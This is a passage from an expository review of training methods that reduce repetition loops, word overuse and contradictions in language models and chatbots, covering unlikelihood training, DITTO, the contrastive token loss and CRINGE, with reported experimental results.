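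The model writes a batch of continuations by greedy decoding. Each receives the reward R = 1 − repetition, with repetition measured on 4-grams as above. Training then subtracts the batch's average reward from each continuation's reward and multiplies the result by the gradient of that continuation's average log-probability. If a batch's two continuations earn 0.95 and 0.55, the average is 0.75, so the first gets a weight of +0.20 and the second −0.20. The update makes every word of the first more likely and every word of the second less likely.

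For the second continuation, this update is negative likelihood with a small weight. The weight falls to zero when all the continuations repeat equally little, which limits that penalty's runaway effect. But the update also lowers the probability of the good words in a repetitive passage. Lagutin and colleagues therefore alternated these updates with ordinary likelihood updates and with sequence-level unlikelihood updates, which identify the repeated tokens.

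In the small version of GPT-2, the combination lowered greedy repetition to between .005 and .020, depending on the settings, compared with about .055 for unlikelihood and likelihood updates alone. In the medium version, repetition fell from .024 to between .011 and .013. Perplexity hardly changed. The combination helped mainly with greedy decoding and narrow sampling. With nucleus sampling from the top 90% of the distribution, repetition was between .006 and .009 for both methods across the two models.

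Lagutin and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, but it made perplexity unstable. They found that giving each token its own reward, for instance according to whether its n-gram was new, worked less well than giving one reward for the whole passage. Training on sampled continuations also worked less well than training on greedy ones.

### How a loop sustains itself

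Neither study explains why a model that has repeated a sentence once tends to go on repeating it. Xu and colleagues investigated this using the same Transformer design and training data (Wikitext-103) as Welleck and colleagues. They fed the model the same sentence many times in a row and recorded the probability of each word at each repetition. When a sentence appeared for the second time, more than 90% of the words were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, but the probabilities rose faster and higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

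Greedy decoding is especially prone to loops because it produces the sentences whose probability rises most with repetition. Xu and colleagues suggest that when the current words match an earlier passage, the model learns to copy the word that came next, which is often a good guess, as with names and set phrases. Only 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before, so the model almost never sees excessive repetition during likelihood training.

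Their remedy, DITTO, creates such cases. It takes a sentence from the training text, repeats it until it fills the model's input, and applies the loss

−log(1 − |p_n − λ·p_(n−1)|)

where p_n is the probability of a word in the n-th repetition and λ is a constant of at most 1. With λ = 0 this would be the ordinary unlikelihood loss. With λ = 0.5, a word that had a probability of 0.8 in one repetition should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. The model therefore learns to let a repeated sentence fade, while ordinary likelihood updates on real text preserve its ability to reuse names. Xu and colleagues report less repetition than with earlier methods and no loss in perplexity.

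*Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) attributes more of the repetition in a model's output to repetition in its training data, and reduces it with "repetition dropout", which limits what the model learns from repeated words. It also examines the effects of model size and of instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and good responses. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) notes that looping has since become less severe as models grew and instruction data improved. Developers still relied on likelihood training for most of this period, so the objective alone cannot explain repetition.

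Pipis and colleagues explain how likelihood training can produce loops. Suppose that the right next step in an argument is hard to identify and the model cannot tell it apart from n − 1 wrong ones, while restating an earlier fact is easy. If the training text takes the right step with probability 0.7 and restates with probability 0.3, the model maximizes likelihood by giving 0.3 to restating and 0.7/n to each of the n candidate steps. With n = 5, each candidate gets 0.14, so greedy decoding restates every time, although the training text usually moved forward. Welleck and colleagues had described this gap between the whole distribution and its top-ranked token.

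They confirmed the effect by training small Transformers to find paths through simple graphs. They also found a second source of loops that requires no hard step. When several choices at a point should be equally likely, the model slightly favours some, and it favours the same ones each time it returns there. Greedy decoding then repeatedly takes the same wrong path. Training data that made already visited branches slightly less likely removed these loops completely. This suggests that better examples can sometimes replace a penalty, though the test was far simpler than real text.

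### Looping in models of 2025 and 2026

Severe looping returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Their training data contains many steps that return to an earlier point, such as checking a result or starting again. Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. Harder problems produced more loops in most models.

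The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, which flattens the distribution the model samples from. This removed most of the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than the larger ones. In the graph task, a model at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have taken 25. Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a stopgap, because it does not correct the model's poor estimates of the right step.

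The leading commercial models loop much more often on some tasks than on others. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Almost none of the commercial models they tested, all from 2025, looped on the AIME problems. On LoopBench, with reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped in 4.7% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5.3% and MiMo-V2-Flash in 23.4%. Open reasoning models looped in 15% to 62% of cases.

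Most loops in the commercial models were repeating strings of digits. Loops of whole statements occurred mainly in open reasoning models and tended to begin when the model was stuck. The model returned to the same idea in different words before it repeated the exact words, so a penalty on repeated n-grams would act only after the underlying failure.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. In their data, looping fell from 62% to 50% between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, but stayed near 30% across three sizes of Qwen3. A larger model evidently helps in some families but not all. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports substantial looping in models of 26 and 31 billion parameters on three prompts known to cause it. On these prompts,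 the 26-billion-parameter model failed to finish in 34 of 48 attempts. In half of those 34, it was repeating the same text, and in the other half it was still correcting itself when it reached the length limit.

Developers can also suppress repetition while the model writes. Standard repetition penalties lower the score of any token that has already appeared, so, like token-level unlikelihood, they penalize words that the text needs to repeat. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) reports that such penalties stop loops only at strengths that also damage formatting and fluency. Its alternative, DRY, lowers a token's score only if the token would extend a sequence that already appears in the text. DRY roughly halved the loop rate in models of 70 and 120 billion parameters and preserved their scores on standard benchmarks.

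Training has achieved larger reductions. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) penalises only the first token of the first repeat and raises the probability of up to 20 plausible alternatives at that position. This fits the account of self-reinforcement, in which the rest of the loop follows easily once the repeat has begun. The loop rate on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of the company's own 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding.

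The token "the" started 11% of loops, more than any other, and words such as "So" and "Wait" were also frequent starters. Liquid AI limited how often these common words appeared as negative examples because suppressing them too strongly made the model reason worse. Training for too long often created new loops.

The same method worked at a much larger scale in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on example responses, the models looped in 13.8% of their outputs on average. The single-token training reduced this to 1.2%. The smallest model improved from 31.1% to 1.2% and the largest from 5.4% to 1.9%. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then lowered the average to 0.6%.

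Reinforcement learning with a penalty on repeated n-grams also removed most of the remaining loops in Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a small reasoning model from January 2026. The share of looping responses was 14.98% after supervised fine-tuning, 4.32% after DPO and 0.36% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does not always reduce looping. Pipis and colleagues found that a Phi-4 reasoning model looped about as much with light reinforcement learning as without it.

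For instruction-following tasks, *Jais 3* also adds an explicit repetition penalty to the reward, much as Lagutin and colleagues did. The penalty uses the worst of four measures: how dominant the most frequent word is, how many n-grams repeat, how many sentences repeat, and how far the text can be compressed. Repetition that the user asked for does not count.

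## Copying, overused words and contradictions in dialogue

Unlikelihood training needs only a rule for choosing negative candidates, so developers can use the same loss against faults other than loops. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) used it against four chatbot faults: copying phrases from the conversation so far, repeating phrases within a reply, overusing common words, and contradicting earlier statements. They started with a Transformer pre-trained on about 2.2 billion examples of Reddit discussion and trained it further on each task.

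### One loss for four faults

The general form of the loss is

−Σ_t Σ_c β(c) · log(1 − p(c | x, y_<t))

Here x is the context, meaning the conversation so far and any background text. The penalty falls on a target text y, and y_<t is the part of it before position t. The inner sum runs over the negative candidates c at that position, and β(c) sets how heavily each one counts. As before, α scales the whole penalty before it joins the likelihood loss. The original repetition loss is the case in which every β equals 1. For a new fault, the developer changes the context, the target, the candidates or the weights:

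| Fault | Target text | Negative candidates | Weight β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the context | The model's own reply | Tokens in an n-gram that already occurs in the context | 1 |
| Repeating itself | The model's own reply | Tokens in an n-gram that occurs earlier in the reply | 1 |
| Overusing common words | The model's own reply | Every token | Grows with the word's overuse |
| Contradicting a stated fact | A sentence labelled as a contradiction | Every token | 1 |

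The model generates its own negative examples for the first three faults, as in sequence-level unlikelihood training. For contradictions, the negative examples come from a dataset, and every word in them is treated as an error, including words that a consistent reply would also need.

### Copying and self-repetition

Li and colleagues tested the two n-gram penalties on three tasks. In ConvAI2, two people get to know each other while each plays a persona, a character described in a few sentences. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a speaker discusses a topic using passages from Wikipedia. In ELI5, the task is to write long answers to questions. They measured perplexity and F1, the word overlap between the generated reply and the human one.

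Self-repetition was worst on ELI5, where 61.7% of the n-grams in an average answer were duplicates under greedy decoding. The penalty on self-repetition lowered this to 5.5%, compared with 1.0% in human answers. F1 rose from .130 to .183, and perplexity rose only slightly, from 21.0 to 21.4. Human judges also preferred the new answers significantly more often. On ConvAI2, the two penalties together cut copying by 69% and self-repetition by 89%, while F1 fell slightly, from .199 to .193.

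Wizard of Wikipedia was harder because a good reply there takes some of its wording from the source passage. Copying in this table is the share of a reply's n-grams that also occur in the context:

| Training | Copying | Self-repetition | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | .441 | .014 | .368 | 8.3 |
| Penalty on copying | .229 | .037 | .346 | 8.8 |
| Penalty on self-repetition | .426 | .001 | .371 | 8.3 |
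| Both penalties | .313 | .009 | .358 | 8.5 |
| Human replies | .160 | .001 | – | – |

The copying penalty halved copying but lowered F1, which suggests that the model also lost some useful copying. It also more than doubled self-repetition. With beam search, the self-repetition penalty alone raised copying from .582 to .645. A model penalized for reusing words from one source can reuse more from the other. Using both penalties avoided this but reduced copying less than the copying penalty did alone. Li and colleagues trained these models on greedy replies and expected that training with beam search would improve the beam-search results.

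### Overused words

A chatbot can avoid every repeated phrase and still sound dull because it keeps choosing common words. To correct this, Li and colleagues counted the tokens in the model's recent replies, for example over the last 256 batches, and compared their frequencies with those in human replies. A token that the model uses too often gets the weight

β(c) = p_model(c) · log(p_model(c) / p_human(c))

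where p_model and p_human are the token's shares of all the tokens in each set of replies. Other tokens get no penalty. If a word makes up 2% of the model's output and 1% of human text, its weight is 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014. A word at 0.02% against 0.01% is overused by the same factor but gets a weight a hundred times smaller. The penalty thus concentrates on the commonest words, and because even their weights are small, α has to be large. Li and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000.

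They sorted the vocabulary into four classes by how often people use each word. The classes account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the words people use in ConvAI2. The table shows the share of the model's output that fell in each class. The last two rows use the original model with nucleus sampling at cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 (the full distribution).

| Model | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest | F1 | Perplexity |
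|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | .400 | .300 | .200 | .100 | – | – |
| Likelihood only | .491 | .282 | .157 | .068 | .199 | 11.4 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1 | .483 | .289 | .163 | .063 | .200 | 11.4 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 10 | .459 | .328 | .154 | .058 | .201 | 11.9 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 100 | .430 | .335 | .163 | .071 | .190 | 12.5 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | .399 | .339 | .188 | .073 | .174 | 14.4 |
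| Sampling, 0.5 | .425 | .322 | .180 | .072 | .160 | 11.4 |
| Sampling, 1 | .394 | .302 | .201 | .101 | .141 | 11.4 |

At α = 1,000, frequent words fell to almost exactly their human share. Of the 9.2 percentage points they lost, 5.7 went to medium-frequency words, which then exceeded their human share, and only 0.5 went to the rarest words. At α = 10, the shares of both rarer classes shrank. Most of the freed probability went to words that were already fairly common because the loss doesn't favour underused ones.

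The strongest setting also had the highest perplexity and the lowest F1 of the trained models. Human judges read whole conversations and chose the partner they would prefer for a long talk. They significantly preferred the models with α = 10 and α = 100 to the original, but not those with α = 1 or α = 1,000. The setting that matched the human share of common words was therefore not the best one for the judges.

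The last row shows that the original model's probabilities already reproduced human word frequencies in all four classes. The overuse arose when decoding kept picking the most probable words. Sampling avoids the overuse without training, but its replies overlap less with the human ones. At roughly the same share of frequent words, unlikelihood training with α = 100 had an F1 of .190, against .160 for sampling, but the training made the model's predictions of human text less accurate.

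A few months later, the same laboratory tried a version of this penalty on BlenderBot, its much larger open chatbot. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) penalised tokens in n-grams that the model produced more often than people do, with α = 0.25. They counted phrases in 100 conversations with crowdworkers. The 15 three-word phrases most common in the likelihood model's conversations occurred 758 times in those conversations, 467 times after unlikelihood training and 56 times in a matching number of human utterances. "Do you have" fell from 110 to 60, but "That sounds like" went from 36 to 37. These counts probably overstate the improvement, because they cover only the likelihood model's favourite phrases and would miss any new stock phrases in the retrained model.

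Human evaluation did not settle whether the change helped. When each version of the chatbot talked to itself, raters found the unlikelihood version more engaging in 54% of 165 comparisons, which could be chance. Against Meena, a Google chatbot, the unlikelihood version won 64% of comparisons for engagingness and the likelihood version won 75%. For sounding human, the unlikelihood version won 70% and the likelihood version 65%. Roller and colleagues argue that conversations of about 14 turns are too short for a stock phrase to become tiresome. Forcing replies to be at least 20 tokens long during decoding had a far clearer effect, with raters preferring the longer replies to unconstrained ones in 83% of comparisons.

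### Contradictions as training examples

Counting words can identify overused ones, but it can't identify contradictions. For example, "I have a dog" is a fine reply unless the speaker has just denied owning one. Li and colleagues therefore needed labeled examples, which they took from a natural language inference (NLI) dataset. NLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

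*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) built the dataset from conversations between people playing personas. Crowdworkers reduced each persona sentence to a three-part fact, such as (I, have pet, dog), and automatic matching linked lines of dialogue to these facts. Two sentences with the same fact were labelled "entailment". Contradictions came from changing one part of the fact, such as "like" to "dislike", "short" to "tall", or three sisters to four. Neutral pairs combined unrelated facts or included small talk.

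In the dataset, a "contradiction" is any two statements that the same person is unlikely to make, such as "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor", although someone could be both. The automatic labels also contain errors. When three crowdworkers checked each pair in the test set, a majority confirmed only 71% of the contradictions. If the training set is similar, nearly three in ten of the sentences that the loss penalises are not clear contradictions.

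Li and colleagues turned each pair into a short dialogue, with the first sentence as the context and the second as the reply. They used entailed and neutral replies as positive examples for likelihood training, and about 110,000 contradictions as targets for the unlikelihood loss. In a second, more realistic task, the context was a full persona and conversation that contained the relevant fact.

### Perplexity of consistent and contradictory replies

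Li and colleagues tested the models by measuring the perplexity of ready-made replies. If a model is consistent, contradictions should have higher perplexity than acceptable replies. The researchers distinguished entailed pairs that had occurred together in a real conversation from pairs that only shared a fact.

| Type of reply | Two sentences, before | After | Full dialogue, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
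| Entailed, from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | – | – |
| Entailed, shared fact only | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Contradiction | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Ordinary ConvAI2 replies | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 |

They also gave the model pairs of replies and counted how often the acceptable one had the lower perplexity. In the two-sentence task, neutral replies had lower perplexity than contradictions 18% of the time before training and 78% after. In full dialogues, the share rose from 37% to 70%.

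The 18% figure makes the original model look worse than it was. A contradiction usually repeats the topic and many of the words of the sentence it contradicts, so it is easy to predict, while a neutral reply may change the subject. The model may therefore prefer the contradiction because it stays on topic. The comparison with entailed replies that share only a fact is fairer, since they stay on topic too. In that comparison, success rose from 41% to 85% with two sentences and from 67% to 89% in full dialogues.

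The perplexity of contradictions rose far less in full dialogues (from 35.9 to 63.5) than in the short task (from 12.5 to 248.9). Perplexity is an average per token, so the gap compounds over a reply. A six-token reply becomes about 30 times less probable with the smaller rise and about 60 million times less probable with the larger one. The effect is probably smaller in full dialogues because the model must find the relevant fact among a persona and several turns of conversation, while in the short task that fact is the only sentence there.

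In the short task, retraining also raised perplexity by half for entailed replies that shared only a fact, perhaps because these resemble the contradictions in subject and phrasing. In full dialogues, acceptable replies of both types became more predictable. The likelihood term may explain that improvement, since the retrained model learned from the acceptable NLI replies and the original model had not. These results therefore cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra positive examples.

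### "I love running"

One of Li and colleagues' examples shows that the penalty can depend on context. The speaker has said that they love watching baseball and basketball, and then adds a remark about running:

| Remark about running | Reply | Label | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not like running though." | "I love running." | Contradiction | 25.5 | 226.9 |
| | "I despise running." | Entailed | 29.9 | 9.4 |
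| "I do like running though." | "I love running." | Entailed | 26.2 | 3.1 |
| | "I despise running." | Contradiction | 42.8 | 247.1 |

The original model gave "I love running" nearly the same perplexity whether or not the speaker liked running. After training, the sentence became much less probable for a speaker who did not like running and much more probable for one who did, which a list of banned phrases could not achieve.

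After the remark that the speaker does not like running, the original model gave "I love running" a probability of about 1 in 420,000 and "I despise running" about 1 in 800,000, making the contradiction nearly twice as likely. The retrained model made the consistent reply about 340,000 times as likely as the contradiction. These figures assume that each reply is four tokens long, counting the full stop. But both replies were improbable to begin with, and a chatbot chooses among a vast number of others. Comparing two fixed sentences cannot show whether it would contradict the remark just as plainly in another way, such as by answering "I run every morning".

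The training had less effect on a contradiction about a number. The speaker had mentioned working in real estate for 12 years, and a near-copy of that sentence with "fifteen years" rose in perplexity only from 3.1 to 17.6. Most of its words repeated the context and stayed easy to predict.

### Contradictions in generated replies

Li and colleagues tested how their models scored and selected replies, and did not count contradictions in replies the models wrote. Such contradictions are easiest to find by questioning a model about what it has said. Roller and colleagues noticed only occasional ones in BlenderBot's ordinary conversations. But in *Addressing Inquiries about History*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a program to question the likelihood-trained version about its earlier statements, and an automatic detector marked about 43% of the answers as contradictory.

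Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, supplied the missing test. They applied the contradiction training to a BlenderBot model with three billion parameters and asked it yes-or-no questions about what it had just said. After "I'm in North Carolina", the question might be "Are you in North Carolina?" or "Aren't you in South Carolina?" Beam search produced ten candidate answers to each, and a classifier sorted them into yes and no. Their setup included the control that the original experiment lacked, a model trained in the same way but with α = 0. Their figures imply these rates, with the "Are you" questions first in each cell:

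| Model | Contradictory candidates | Lists with only contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 29% / 43% | 14% / 23% |
| α = 0 | 59% / 24% | 0% / 0.4% |
| α = 1 | 13% / 16% | 6% / 10% |
| α = 10 | 12% / 9% | 9% / 6% |

The penalty therefore reduced contradictions in generated text, and the positive examples alone do not explain the improvement. It also made the candidates more uniform. The α = 0 model's lists nearly always included at least one consistent answer, which a separate filter could have selected. With the penalty, 6% to 10% of the lists had no consistent answer for a filter to select. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) also reports fewer generated contradictions after unlikelihood training, though the paper's own loss did better.

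Live conversation gave a less favourable result. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, studied a related fault in a fantasy role-playing game, where BlenderBot often took on its partner's identity. In one case, a guest talking to a thief announced that it was the thief. They had a classifier judge the model's own replies word by word and applied the unlikelihood loss where the words pointed to the wrong character. Crowdworkers then held 100 conversations with each model and marked the faults in every reply:

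| Model | Contradictions | Mistaken identity | Replies without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 8.3% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| Unlikelihood, worst token only | 8.7% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| Unlikelihood, all wrong-character tokens | 11.6% | 10.5% | 67.7% |
| Re-ranking by the classifier | 4.8% | 5.6% | 80.3% |
| Extra attention to the character description | 4.1% | 4.0% | 83.8% |

The heavier penalty made both faults more common, although it targeted identity rather than contradiction as such. Shuster and colleagues suggest that the penalty misses too many other words that lead to the same mistake, as in the "I run every morning" problem. *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that punishing contradictions token by token can also make replies incoherent, which is consistent with the fall in faultless replies.

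The two methods at the bottom of the table don't suppress any words in training. Re-ranking generates several replies and picks the one the classifier rates best. The other method makes the model use its character description again as it generates each word. It also used a longer context than the other methods in the table. Here, reusing the description worked better than penalising replies that conflicted with it.

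### Later work on consistency

Some later systems kept the contradiction penalty but applied it to only one part of the model. *BoB* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses two decoders, one to draft a reply and another to make it consistent with the chatbot's persona. Only the second was trained with the unlikelihood loss, on about 130,000 contradictory pairs from general text rather than dialogue data, which is scarcer. The system beat earlier ones on most measures, particularly consistency, though part of the gain may come from its new architecture.

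*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) separates the two jobs further, using one output to predict the next word and another to classify whether each possible word would lead to a bad reply. Decoding combines the two. Negative examples directly train only the second output, although both share most of the network. An independent classifier labelled 92.1% of the model's replies free of contradiction, compared with 77.0% for the ordinary model and 87.0% with re-ranking, while F1 stayed at .171.

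These methods all need examples that resemble chatbots' mistakes, and contradictions written by people are a poor substitute. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of about 10,500 contradictory replies from eight chatbots, including ChatGPT. For seven of the eight, at least 8% of a sample of these replies also contradicted themselves, as when a model said it had visited a place in a country where it had never been. None of 200 human-written contradictions did so. A detector trained on human-written examples was 95% accurate on such examples but only 54% to 66% accurate on the chatbots' replies, where chance is 50%. Training on other chatbots' contradictions raised accuracy on these replies to between 69% and 80%. Dialogue NLI also consists of sentences written by people, apart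 from the swapped numbers, so the original contradiction training probably missed many typical errors.

Larger models still have this problem. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence that language models drift from an assigned persona when they debate, collaborate or adapt to a user's preferences. It proposes several measures of consistency and uses reinforcement learning over many turns instead of penalizing single replies. *OSPD* (2026) trains a model on its conversations with a simulated partner, who mostly chats naturally rather than probing for facts. A judge reads the entire dialogue and scores how stable the character's personality is, how well its factual claims agree and how consistent its style is. It accepts the dialogue only if all three scores are at least 70. Such a judge can catch a gradual change of character that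 no two sentences reveal, whereas Dialogue NLI assumes that every contradiction lies in a single pair of sentences.

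## Losses that name a better token

The unlikelihood loss makes a token less probable without specifying which token should replace it. In 2022, two research groups changed the loss to pair each penalised token with a specific alternative. One group took the alternative from human text. The other group's CRINGE loss took it from the model's own predictions and reduced contradictions more than unlikelihood training did.

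### Several negative candidates at once

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* that unlikelihood training promotes irrelevant tokens, which are neither the correct next token nor a negative candidate. They also argue that when there are several negative candidates, it can promote one of them.

Their analysis covers only the penalty. When the likelihood term is included, penalizing a single candidate raises irrelevant logits only if that candidate's probability exceeds 1/(1 + α). With several candidates, the sum of p/(1 − p) over all of them must exceed 1/α. At α = 1, two candidates with probabilities just above one third are enough.

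Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1. At α = 1, the update to the less likely candidate is −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.233 = 0.033. The update raises this candidate slightly because the penalty on the more likely one adds 0.233.

The derivation by Welleck and colleagues overlooks this effect because it applies the single-candidate formula to each of several candidates.

The flaw is limited in scope. At α = 1 with two candidates, the less probable one rises only while the more probable one has a probability above two thirds, which is uncommon on human text. The flaw cannot occur in sequence-level unlikelihood training, which has at most one candidate per position.

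### The contrastive token loss

Jiang and colleagues add a second loss to ordinary likelihood training:

log(1 + Σ_c exp(a_c − a_y))

Here a_y is the logit of the actual next token and a_c is the logit of a negative candidate, so exp(a_c − a_y) equals the probability ratio p_c/p_y. The loss adds up these ratios. It is close to zero when every candidate is much less probable than the actual next token, and it grows as any candidate becomes more probable relative to that token.

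This is the same as likelihood training on a vocabulary that contains only the correct token and the candidates. The negative gradient is −p_c/(p_y + Σp_c) for each candidate's logit, and the correct token's logit gets the sum of these values with the opposite sign. The logits of all other tokens do not appear in the formula, so they get no direct gradient.

The table continues the example, with a correct token at 0.15 and an irrelevant one at 0.05. Both columns of updates include the likelihood term.

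| Token | Probability | Update with unlikelihood | Update with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger candidate | 0.70 | −1.322 | −1.437 |
| Weaker candidate | 0.10 | +0.033 | −0.205 |
| Correct | 0.15 | +1.217 | +1.692 |
| Irrelevant | 0.05 | +0.072 | −0.050 |

The contrastive loss moves every logit in the intended direction, but the two losses produce more similar probabilities than one would expect from the logits. With a learning rate of 0.1 applied directly to the logits, the weaker candidate rises from 0.100 to 0.107 under unlikelihood and to 0.105 under the contrastive loss. The stronger candidate loses so much probability that every other token gains some.

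The two losses differ more when the tokens are rare, as most candidates in human text are. If a single candidate and the correct token both have a probability of 0.02, the unlikelihood penalty pushes the candidate's logit down by 0.02 and the contrastive loss pushes it down by 0.5. The contrastive loss keeps pushing until the candidate is well below the correct token.

For article text, Jiang and colleagues use the preceding 60 tokens as candidates, because using all earlier tokens worked less well. A token that occurs several times in this window counts several times. If "the" is the only candidate and is as probable as the correct token, the push on it is 0.5 when it occurs once and 0.83 when it occurs five times. Function words therefore get some of the strongest penalties, although the loss exempts them where they are the correct next token.

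Earlier work had used similar ideas. *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples* (2020) replaced the unlikelihood term with a margin between a correct word and an incorrect one to improve a model's grammar. Lin and colleagues' ScaleGrad favours all tokens not yet used in the text. It multiplies their probabilities by a constant below 1, rescales the distribution and applies the likelihood loss to the result. When the actual next token is new, its artificially low probability makes training raise its logit more strongly. No other token's logit is raised. ScaleGrad cut repeated 3-grams from 42.4% to 14.3%, compared with 29.1% for token-level unlikelihood. Perplexity rose from 13.2 to 14.2 with ScaleGrad and to 16.1 with unlikelihood.

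### Results on articles and conversations

Jiang and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikitext-103 with each loss. The model then continued 50-token openings for 100 tokens. The table gives the share of repeated 4-grams, the number of distinct tokens under greedy decoding, and perplexity on sequences of 512 and 50 tokens.

| Training | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, beam | Distinct tokens | Perplexity, 512 | Perplexity, 50 |
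|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 50.9% | 61.7% | 12,787 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 33.9% | 44.8% | 14,071 | 18.9 | 26.6 |
| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 14.4% | 10.4% | 14,378 | 18.9 | 27.4 |
| Contrastive token loss | 0.8% | 3.8% | 22,832 | 18.7 | 64.0 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 1.1% | 19,034 | – | – |

The contrastive loss nearly eliminated repeated phrases under greedy decoding, but it also suppressed ordinary reuse of words. Repeats made up 22% of single tokens, compared with 30% in human text.

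Jiang and colleagues call the contrastive loss's effect on perplexity minor, but this is true only of long sequences. On 50-token sequences, perplexity was about two and a half times that of the likelihood model. They applied the loss only to the first 150 tokens of each training sequence, so the average over 512 tokens includes many positions where the loss was not applied. The continuations in the test also fell within the first 150 tokens. They cite sample texts as evidence that quality did not suffer.

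Crowdworkers compared continuations of 100 openings after the researchers had removed highly repetitive examples. Overall, they preferred the contrastive model to the sequence-level unlikelihood model by 48% to 43%, a difference that could be chance, but rated it slightly lower on coherence (39% to 45%). They significantly preferred it to top-k sampling (58% to 36%), and preferred human text to it (67% to 27%). The contrastive loss produced far fewer loops than unlikelihood, but there is no clear evidence that its other text was better.

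The unlikelihood baseline may also have been weak. Welleck and colleagues had reduced repetition to 4.2% in the medium GPT-2, compared with 14.4% here in the small one. Jiang and colleagues trained their sequence-level model at a tenth of the usual learning rate, because the usual rate reduced repetition further but produced strings such as "Old boat boat torch torch". The contrastive loss could be used at a rate 100 times higher than the sequence-level model's without this fault. Jiang and colleagues also found that the unlikelihood model's predictions all became uncertain late in a passage, plausibly because the loss penalises repeats without supplying replacements.

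In dialogue, unlikelihood already removed most repeated 4-grams, which left the contrastive loss less room to improve on it. Jiang and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot on five collections of conversations and required replies of at least 20 tokens. Under greedy decoding, repeated 4-grams fell from 6.62% to 0.28% with sequence-level unlikelihood and to 0.05% with the contrastive loss, compared with 0.06% in human replies. Perplexity rose from 13.3 to 13.9 with unlikelihood and to 14.7 with the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss did reduce single-token repetition much further, to 9.2%, compared with 15.6% for unlikelihood and 8.3% in human replies.

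### CRINGE: a competitor from the model's own predictions

The contrastive token loss needs a correct token at every position where it applies a penalty. Replies labeled as insulting or contradictory don't come with correct tokens, because the label marks the reply as bad without giving a replacement for each word. CRINGE (ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration), by Adolphs and colleagues, instead uses a token to which the model already assigns a high probability.

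At each position in a bad reply, the method takes the model's five most probable tokens other than the one in the reply. It draws one of these in proportion to its probability and applies the loss

log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

where s⁻ is the logit of the token in the bad reply and s⁺ the logit of the token drawn. The loss pushes the bad token's logit down by p⁻/(p⁻ + p⁺) and the competitor's logit up by the same amount. A separate likelihood term trains the model on good replies.

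Suppose a bad token has probability 0.60 and three alternatives have probabilities 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. CRINGE samples the alternatives 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% of the time, and the average upward pushes on their logits are 0.44, 0.21 and 0.12. Unlikelihood pushes them up by 0.375, 0.15 and 0.075, in nearly the same proportions. CRINGE therefore favors likely alternatives without any judgment that they are better. It differs from unlikelihood mainly in that it doesn't push up tokens outside the top five, and it pushes harder when the bad token is rare but still competitive with the alternatives.

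CRINGE training is iterative. After the first round, the model writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the next round trains on the old and new examples together. Adolphs and colleagues ran two rounds.

### Three tests against unlikelihood

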